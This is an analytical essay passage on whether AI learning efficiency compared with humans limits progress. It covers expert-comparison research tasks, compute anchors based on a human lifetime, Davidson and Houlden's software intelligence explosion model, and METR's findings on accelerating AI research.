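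Jaffe and Sherburn also recruited 24 experts to work under the same conditions, with the same programmer and no AI help in designing experiments. They paid each expert to spend 4 to 16 hours reading up on the subject first. They then compared models with the best human attempt at each problem. If that attempt took 40 hours of computing to reach a score and a model took 20, the model's multiplier was 2.

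Claude Opus 5.5 had an average multiplier of 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.15 to 4.37. An average run cost $282, compared with $9,123 for an expert. The leading models' multiplier has doubled about every 3.0 months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before then. The quality of their final results has doubled only every 14.6 months, with no sign of acceleration. Models have therefore improved more at reaching an expert's result quickly than at surpassing it.

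Part of the saving comes from predicting results, since a researcher who knows how an experiment will turn out doesn't need to run it. Jaffe and Sherburn asked models to predict the scores of 1,173 experiments from their descriptions and the earlier results. The models' error was about halfway between the error from repeating the last score and the lowest error that random variation allows. More thinking may also help. When the researchers made Claude Opus 5.0 keep working between experiments until it had written 200,000 tokens or the current experiment had finished, its efficiency rose by an estimated 38%, though the increase could be due to chance.

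The tasks suited this kind of efficiency because scoring usually took less than ten minutes and gave a clear measure of progress, which researchers often lack. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method from the models on four of the problems, Claude Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54. With only four problems, this drop could be due to chance, and the experts it was compared with had seen their scores. The models were also worse than the experts at telling a real improvement from a lucky run. The strongest experts began by measuring how much results varied between identical runs, while Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment.

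Jaffe and Sherburn found no component new to the research literature in the 540 AI submissions they classified, but they found none in the experts' submissions either. The test also didn't cover choosing which problem to work on. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked models which of two AI safety research proposals was better. Claude Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers 60% of the time, compared with 77% for another researcher and 50% for guessing.

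### Practice in the real world

Reed (2026) argues in *The Goodhart Singularity* that skill at AI research won't quickly produce skill at everything else. In Reed's view, people and machines become good at what they practise, and for most work the data needed for practice don't exist. Public code archives contain the work itself, but text about negotiating or running a company is mostly description and advice. Training on that text is like training AlphaZero on chess commentary instead of games, and better sample efficiency can't help a learner that has no relevant data.

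Reed doesn't expect simulation to supply the missing data. A system that has never done a job can't tell whether a simulation of that job rewards the right things, so it may improve its test scores without getting better at the job. (The title refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good one when people make it a target.) Reed notes that human maintainers would reject almost half of the code changes that automatic graders accepted on one popular programming test. Simulation also can't supply market information that doesn't exist until people decide what to buy. Reed concludes that AI companies will have to put their systems to work throughout the economy to get the data, and that this will be slow and expensive.

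TasteVal doesn't refute this, because AI research is mostly programming, which Reed treats as an exception. The results on unfamiliar puzzle games challenge it more. GPT-6 Astra learned new rules within a session from fewer actions than people needed, so a system may not need extensive practice at each task. But those games were easier to learn from than a negotiation, because their goals were fixed and they had no randomness.

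Driving supports Reed's claim that some skills require contact with the real world. Reed emphasises interaction in serial time, meaning one step after another, but much of this contact can happen in parallel, since a million cars can meet a million different situations on the same afternoon. Steps have to happen in order only when each one depends on the result of the one before.

### Delays that better choices can't remove

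Suppose a project needs 20 experiments in sequence, and a researcher with TasteVal's multiplier of 2.3 can reach the same result in nine. If each experiment takes two hours, the project shrinks from 40 hours to 18. If each is a medical trial that follows patients for five years, it shrinks from 100 years to 45. The better researcher needs 11 fewer trials, but each of the remaining nine still takes five years. Similarly, Jaffe and Sherburn point out that more computer chips allow more experiments in each round but don't provide extra rounds of learning from the results.

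More resources can shorten some medical delays. If a trial needs a certain number of heart attacks to reach a result, enrolling twice as many patients lets it reach that number in about half the time, just as more cars accumulate miles faster. Researchers can also test several treatments at once if the design of one trial doesn't depend on the outcome of another.

Researchers can measure an early sign, such as a blood test result or a shrinking tumour, instead of waiting for a later outcome if the two are closely enough linked, but the link can fail. In the late 1980s, doctors hoped that drugs to suppress irregular heartbeats after a heart attack would save lives. The drugs did suppress the irregular beats, but a large trial found that patients who took them were more likely to die than those who did not.

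It takes five years to measure directly how many patients survive for five years after a new treatment. A better model of the disease could help researchers choose a more promising treatment to test, and a larger trial would make the answer more precise, but neither would shorten the wait. A company that started a hundred such trials on the same day would get a hundred answers, but it would still have to wait five years for them.

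## Forecasts that use the human learner as a yardstick

Nobody can calculate the least computation needed to learn what an educated adult knows. But people do learn it, so forecasters have used the computation in a human life as a reference point. Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, did this in a 2020 draft report on when AI would transform the economy. Cotra's "lifetime anchor" multiplies an estimate of the brain's computing rate by the time a person takes to become a capable adult:

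10^15 operations a second × 10^9 seconds (about 32 years) = 10^24 operations

The first number is very uncertain. In a report for the same organisation, Joseph Carlsmith treated rates from 10^13 to 10^17 operations per second as plausible, which would put the total for a lifetime between 10^22 and 10^26 operations.

Cotra doubted that 10^24 operations would be enough and gave the lifetime anchor only 5% of the weight in the forecast. Another anchor, the total computation in all nervous systems over the course of evolution, is about 10^41 operations. The two differ by 17 orders of magnitude, mainly because only the second includes the process that gave people their priors.

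In 2022, developers passed the 10^24 operations estimated for a human brain over a lifetime. Google's language model PaLM took about 2.5 × 10^24 operations to train, and it couldn't do most people's jobs. The largest Llama 3 model took about 36 lifetimes' worth. Matching the brain's total was therefore not enough with the methods of the time.

Recent disclosures make the anchor look better. In December 2026, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that the company had trained most of that year's Claude models with fewer than 10^26 operations, and some with far fewer, according to *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs* from the Chinese news site IT之家. Those models can do much of a programmer's work, and training each one took less than 100 lifetimes of computation.

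This yardstick measures computation, while the ratio of 150,000 between a language model's tokens and a child's words measures data. The two can differ because a brain does so much computation for each word it hears. Dividing 10^24 operations by 100 million words gives 10^16 operations per word, about 4,000 times what the largest Llama 3 model used per token in training. Much of the brain's computation, however, has nothing to do with language.

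### From a human lifetime to the limits of software

Davidson and Houlden, in Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), use the same 10^24 to estimate how much better AI could still become. (Forethought studies the effects of advanced AI.) They imagine that an AI company can replace each of its researchers with 30 equally capable AI systems that think 30 times as fast. The company gets no more chips, so its AI can improve only through software, which includes algorithms, data and everything else except computation. Better software makes the AI researchers more productive, and they in turn improve the software. Davidson and Houlden call this loop a software intelligence explosion.

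The loop can't go on forever, because even the best possible software needs some computation to learn. To estimate how far away that limit is, they suppose that the first such AI takes 10^28 operations to train and does as much useful work per operation as a human expert. Human learning takes 10^24 operations in their estimate, so the AI would be four orders of magnitude less efficient at learning. They widen this gap to a range of 2 to 6 orders of magnitude, add 4 to 10 for possible improvements on human learning, and get a total of 6 to 16.

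They also convert this total into years. Effective compute (the computation a developer uses multiplied by the gains from better software) has recently grown about tenfold a year, so each order of magnitude counts as one year of progress at that rate.

The estimate depends on how much computation the starting model is assumed to need for training. A few months earlier, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?*, assumed a future model trained with 10^29 operations and got 9 to 17 orders of magnitude. McCandlish's disclosure suggests a lower starting point. If a company can train an automated researcher with 10^26 operations, the gap to human learning is only two orders of magnitude, and the total falls to between 6 and 12.

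### Seven ways to improve on human learning

The four to ten orders of magnitude beyond human learning come from multiplying seven estimates.

| Possible improvement | Estimated gain |
|---|---|
| More data for a brain of this size | 10 to 100,000 times |
| A larger share of relevant data | 3 to 10 times |
| Better data | 3 to 300 times |
| Freedom from the brain's physical constraints | 3 to 100 times |
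| Extending the differences between people | 3 to 10 times |
| A better learning algorithm | 3 to 30 times |
| Better coordination | 3 to 10 times |

The largest estimate comes from the Chinchilla law's ratio of about 20 training tokens per parameter. Davidson and Houlden count the brain's 10^14 synapses as parameters and assume it receives one data point per second for 30 years, or about 10^9 data points. By the Chinchilla ratio, the brain is far too large for its data, and a smaller network trained on more data could match its performance with about 30,000 times less computation.

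This calculation is hard to believe. With the corrected constants from Besiroglu and colleagues, it implies that a network with about 300 million parameters, trained on 7 billion tokens of text, would match the brain. That network is smaller than the largest version of GPT-2, a 2019 model whose paragraphs were often incoherent. People are much more capable than GPT-2, so the brain must learn far more from each data point than the scaling law predicts.

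If the brain learns as much from one data point as a network does from 100,000 tokens, which is roughly the ratio the whole comparison assumes, its 10^9 data points are worth 10^14 tokens. The brain's size and data are then nearly in balance, and by the same formula a better balance would save less than half the computation. If human learning follows a curve of this shape, people can't be both extremely efficient with data and badly short of it. Davidson and Houlden warn, however, that the brain may have a completely different optimum.

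The second estimate assumes that an AI researcher has spent at most eight hours a day on relevant learning, and probably much less, because some of that time went to subjects such as poetry and history. But some general experience is useful, as Dubey and colleagues showed with a platform game.

Better data could mean explanations by an outstanding teacher, or demonstrations by an AI that is already better than any person. Thinking Machines' saving from using a teacher model falls within the estimated range, if the resources used to train the teacher are not counted.

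The estimate for physical constraints is about how brains are built. Signals travel slowly between distant parts of a brain, each synapse adjusts using only nearby information, and a brain can't reuse one set of connection strengths in several places. Software avoids these problems but has others, such as the time chips spend fetching data from memory. It also won't have evolved together with its hardware.

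The next two estimates are more speculative. People differ widely in ability, and Davidson and Houlden suggest that combining the best genetic variants, and making more changes of the same kind, might raise intelligence by more than 100 IQ points. They also expect that a better learning algorithm is possible, because evolution searches blindly and had to fit its algorithm into the genome. As an example of the inefficient designs a blind search can produce, they mention a giraffe nerve that runs down the neck and back up to end near where it started.

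Finally, people have to coordinate through language, while copies of an AI could share their internal states directly. This sharing would make a team of copies more capable, but it wouldn't make each copy learn more efficiently.

Multiplying the lower figures gives about four orders of magnitude, and multiplying the upper ones gives 14. The original article gave the upper product as 12. After a reader checked the sum, Davidson corrected it but kept 10 as the model's upper limit, because 14 seemed extremely high and some gains might overlap. Without the first estimate, the product would be between three and nine orders of magnitude.

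### How the ceiling slows progress

Davidson and Houlden model progress as a series of doublings in the quality of software. A doubling is any improvement as useful as being able to run twice as many copies of the AI. The length of each doubling depends on the previous one:

next doubling time = previous doubling time × 2^(p(1/r − 1))

Here r is the number of times software doubles when the total research effort so far doubles. Progress accelerates if r is above 1, because each doubling takes less time than the last, and slows if r is below 1. The other number, p, measures how much adding researchers in parallel speeds up the work, and affects how sharply the pace changes.

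Their median estimates are 1.2 for r and 0.3 for p. They assume that software has recently doubled every three months and that automating research makes software improve eight times as fast. The first doubling after automation therefore takes about 11 days, and the next takes about 3% less time.

The limit affects the forecast through r, which falls by the same amount with every doubling and reaches zero at the limit. Starting from 1.2, r drops to 1 after a sixth of the distance to the limit (counted in doublings), and progress then begins to slow. Halfway to the limit, r is 0.6 and each doubling takes 15% longer than the one before. If the limit is 6 orders of magnitude away, progress accelerates for one order of magnitude. If it is 16 away, progress accelerates for nearly three. If r started at 2.4, progress would accelerate for 58% of the distance.

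To get probabilities, Davidson and Houlden ran the model many times with values drawn at random from their ranges. They put the chance of at least three years of AI progress within one year at about 60%, and the chance of at least ten years at about 20%.

The distance to the limit mainly affects the chance of larger speed-ups. In reply to a reader, Davidson reran the model with up to 16 orders of magnitude of improvement beyond human learning instead of 10. The chance of three years' progress in one year hardly changed, while the chance of ten years' progress in one year rose from roughly 15% to roughly 25%. The chance of more than 15 years' progress within four months rose from almost nothing to about 10%. A short burst of progress ends long before the limit has much effect, so the limit matters more for how large an intelligence explosion gets than for whether one happens.

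The shape of the slowdown is also an assumption. Davidson and Houlden accept that r might drop much sooner if further gains require huge experiments, or that it might hold steady until software is within one order of magnitude of the limit.

### The charge of guesswork

One critic asked why a better learning algorithm should give a 3- to 30-fold improvement rather than a 300-fold or 3-million-fold one, since known physical limits hardly constrain the figure. The critic worried that a long paper with equations and a simulation would make readers think evidence supported these ranges when there was almost none.

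Davidson replied that the method had been to interview people with relevant expertise, ask for their guesses and have others review the results. Davidson agreed that this part was especially ungrounded and that a much wider range would be reasonable, but disputed that the paper had no evidence about the limit. Ten orders of magnitude is very large compared with past gains. The computation needed to match GPT-2 fell by two orders of magnitude in three years, and researchers had found no clear examples of much larger gains. Davidson also argued that writing the model down lets readers replace the guesses with their own.

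Another reader pointed out a flaw in the comparison with past gains. The GPT-2 figure measures the computation needed to reach a fixed level of performance, and that amount must stop falling at some point. The ceiling concerns the performance achievable with a fixed amount of computation, which may have more room to improve. The reader added that the cost of transistors fell by about eight orders of magnitude between 1969 and 2005. Davidson conceded that this weakened the case against a high ceiling.

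The critic is right about the upper end. The distance to human learning depends on two quantities that researchers can at least try to measure. They have no learner beyond the human level to measure, so the 10 is a judgment about which numbers sound too large.

### Opposite conclusions from the same gap

Byrnes treats the human brain as evidence that a much better learning algorithm exists. Byrnes expects researchers to find one eventually and thinks it could run human-level AI on a single consumer graphics card. The computing speed is not absurd, since a high-end card performs some 10^14 to 10^15 low-precision operations a second, close to the usual estimate for a brain. At the higher rate, training that needs 10^24 operations would take one card decades, but a thousand cards could finish it in about 12 days.

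Memory is a bigger problem. Storing one byte for each of 10^14 synapses would take 100,000 gigabytes, and a card has about 32. The claim can therefore be true only if most of what synapses store is unnecessary or software can store it far more compactly. Landauer's estimate of 125 megabytes for a lifetime's memories makes this conceivable but doesn't prove it.

Others draw the opposite conclusion, that if machines still need so much more data than people, something important is missing and human-level AI is a long way off. Earlier in 2026 Patel expected superintelligence to take at least most of a decade. *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* takes a third view, that developers can close much of the gap by using more computation. According to *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Dario Amodei*, Anthropic's chief executive considers the difference between human and machine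 learning an interesting puzzle but probably not an obstacle.

Human learners show that their efficiency is physically possible, but not how soon anyone will find out how to match it. For example, in the 1880s chemists learned that bacteria on the roots of peas and beans turn nitrogen from the air into a form plants can use, at ordinary temperature and pressure. Industry has made fertiliser from air since 1913. This fertiliser now helps feed much of the world, but most of it is still made at several hundred degrees and more than a hundred atmospheres.

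AI developers may match human abilities by using much more data, without ever discovering how the brain learns from less. The gap in data efficiency would then be no reason to expect a delay in reaching that level. It would still leave room for rapid improvement later, and Davidson and Houlden use the gap to argue this.

The proof also covers the whole human learner, including its inherited priors. If the saving comes mostly from an algorithm, researchers need to find that algorithm. If it comes mostly from priors, they need to find the priors or have a machine learn them from data, as pretraining does.

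### Whether a shortage of data would stop an intelligence explosion

A 2026 essay from Forethought addresses the most direct objection to AI quickly taking over human work, which is that models would need millions of examples of every job. It argues that an intelligence explosion would first produce a learning algorithm at least as sample-efficient as a person's, and that human learning proves such an algorithm is possible. AI companies could then collect the data they need within months. For each occupation, 1,000 people recording their screens and wearing cameras for four months would provide about 300 years of experience.

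The essay predicts that a learning algorithm discovered inside a data centre would also work outside it. A network trained on chess plays Go badly, but AlphaZero used the same learning method to master both games. The transformer was designed for text but also handles images and sound, and human learning evolved among hunters but now lets people understand string theory. Developers could also test new methods on very different digital tasks before trying them on real work.

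These examples show that a learning method can work in a new domain, but not that it stays efficient there. Mice learn to find water in a labyrinth far faster than they learn to turn a wheel for it, though they use the same brain for both. AlphaZero also had the exact rules of each game. The 300 years of parallel recordings contain no decision whose consequences took longer than four months to appear.

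Whether AI could discover such an algorithm is a harder question, since the first automated researchers would presumably still learn inefficiently. One of two obstacles Forethought describes is that companies now improve their data largely by drawing on what experts know, for instance by paying former bankers to build financial models. Once AI is better than the experts, it has to produce better data itself, by thinking for longer or by inventing harder problems whose answers it can check.

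Forethought calls the other obstacle a paradigm tax. Models understand the transformer well because people have written millions of posts, tutorials and programs about it. When an AI invents a replacement, no such collection exists, and a few AI-written papers won't be enough as long as models need many varied examples to master an idea. The AI might match human researchers on old techniques but fall behind them on the new ones it invents. It could write the missing examples itself, though this would take resources.

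The essay argues that both obstacles would slow every step of an intelligence explosion, but that each step would still be shorter than the one before. Suppose it would otherwise take four months to get from human-level to somewhat superhuman AI and one more month to reach superintelligence. If the shortage of data makes each step 50% longer, the first takes six months and the second takes one and a half months. The author would be surprised if the whole process took more than twice as long.

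The conclusion depends on the burden being about the same at each step. If the second step took six times as long instead, both would last six months and there would be no acceleration. The burden might grow this way if superhuman work gets harder to check the further it goes beyond what people can judge. The essay's reason to expect otherwise is that human data are equally unavailable for every step above human level, but replacing those data could still be harder at some steps than at others.

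One reader of the essay suspected that acceleration might be impossible before AI reaches roughly human sample efficiency, because judging which research is promising requires learning quickly from a few recent results. Forethought itself says that a lack of data could significantly delay the automation of AI research. It also acknowledges that nobody knows how much the sample efficiency of training has improved.

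### How fast software is improving

Researchers have better estimates for computation. The research group Epoch AI's best guess is that the training computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls about tenfold a year, with an 80% chance that the true factor is between 2 and 50. If that trend applied here, the gap of four orders of magnitude would close in about four years at the tenfold rate, 13 years at the twofold rate and a little over two years at the fiftyfold rate.

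Other estimates vary as much. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) puts the improvement at about sixfold a year. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) puts it at 16 to 60 times a year, based on how little computation later models need to match the scores of earlier ones. A commenter on *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress* objected that the high figure comes mainly from Llama 3.1 and Grok 3, whose developers had used a lot of computation to make up for inefficient methods, which made the models easy to overtake.

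It is also unclear what these numbers measure. Epoch AI observes that a tenfold efficiency gain each year would make DeepSeek-V3, a model from late 2024, about a million times more efficient than GPT-2, even though their designs are fairly similar. Better data probably explain much of the difference. If so, the learners themselves have improved less than the trend suggests, and part of the gain came from the people who wrote, filtered or graded the data.

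Another part may depend on scale. In one set of experiments that Epoch AI discusses, the transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design at 10^15 operations and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. Developers would get such gains only as they trained larger models. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* likewise traces much of the progress to the transformer and the corrected balance between model size and data. Davidson and Houlden's scenario holds computation constant, so gains that depend on growing scale would stop.

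Evidence from late 2026 reduces that worry. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, writes that algorithmic progress has been the main source of growth in model capabilities in recent years, although computation remains perhaps the most important resource for research. The article also reports that the company's pretraining loss has fallen, but a lower loss can come from more text as well as from better learning.

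In November the evaluation organisation METR published an external assessment of Anthropic. According to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR found that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* quotes METR as confident that faster growth in training computation did not cause the acceleration, and as guessing that AI assistance accounts for about 80% of it.

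If half of earlier progress came from software, as Davidson and Houlden assume, doubling the overall rate without faster growth in computation means that software is improving three times as fast as before. Their median estimate for fully automated research is eight times as fast. The finding therefore fits an early stage of their scenario, but METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check much of it.

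METR also estimates each model's time horizon, which is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes skilled people. In another November post, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*, METR put the doubling time at about 3.6 months, or tenfold growth a year. An earlier analysis, *METR Time Horizons*, had found the same rate at the start of the year, compared with about threefold per year before 2024. Individual estimates can be very rough. Lee (2026) notes in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR's range for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours.

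Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, link this growth to growth in computation, which is used for both research and training. In their model, slower growth in computation would slow progress too. But they assume that better software can't set off an explosion by itself, so their result is not evidence against one.

Time horizons measure what a finished model can do, not how much experience it needed. A company could lengthen them by training on more examples of long tasks. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found that progress sped up on several measures, but not on an index that gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. The article suggests that developers haven't focused their training on such conditions. If so, some of the faster progress comes from practice on particular kinds of task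 rather than from a better general ability to learn.

### Patel, Erdil and the next few years

In November 2026 Patel abandoned the long forecast. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), Patel expects AI to equal the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. But Patel still makes the sample-efficiency argument, maintaining in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026) that models lack basic learning abilities and that this limits their usefulness at work.

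AI research now seems to Patel to resemble mathematics, where AI advanced very quickly through persistence and checkable results. On this view, AI systems that learn inefficiently can first automate AI research and then find better ways to learn. TasteVal supports the first step, since models already choose experiments efficiently when scores are clear and quick. The second step still depends on how hard it is to find a better learning method.

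In *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence*, Lambert (2026) accepts that AI will become superhuman at the engineering side of research but doesn't expect this to make the models dramatically different in nature. The economist Robin Hanson's *How Low-Dimensional Is Intelligence?* raises a related doubt. An AI that excels at mathematics and programming may still have to learn most other jobs one at a time if intelligence consists of many particular skills, though progress in those fields should spread if intelligence rests on a few general ways of learning.

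In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Ege Erdil gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029, while Daniel Kokotajlo put it above 50%. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040, but Erdil expects that by 2027 AI will be able to beat any video game on the online shop Steam and control robots well enough to fold laundry at roughly human speed. Neither the video game prediction nor the laundry prediction specifies how much practice the systems would need.
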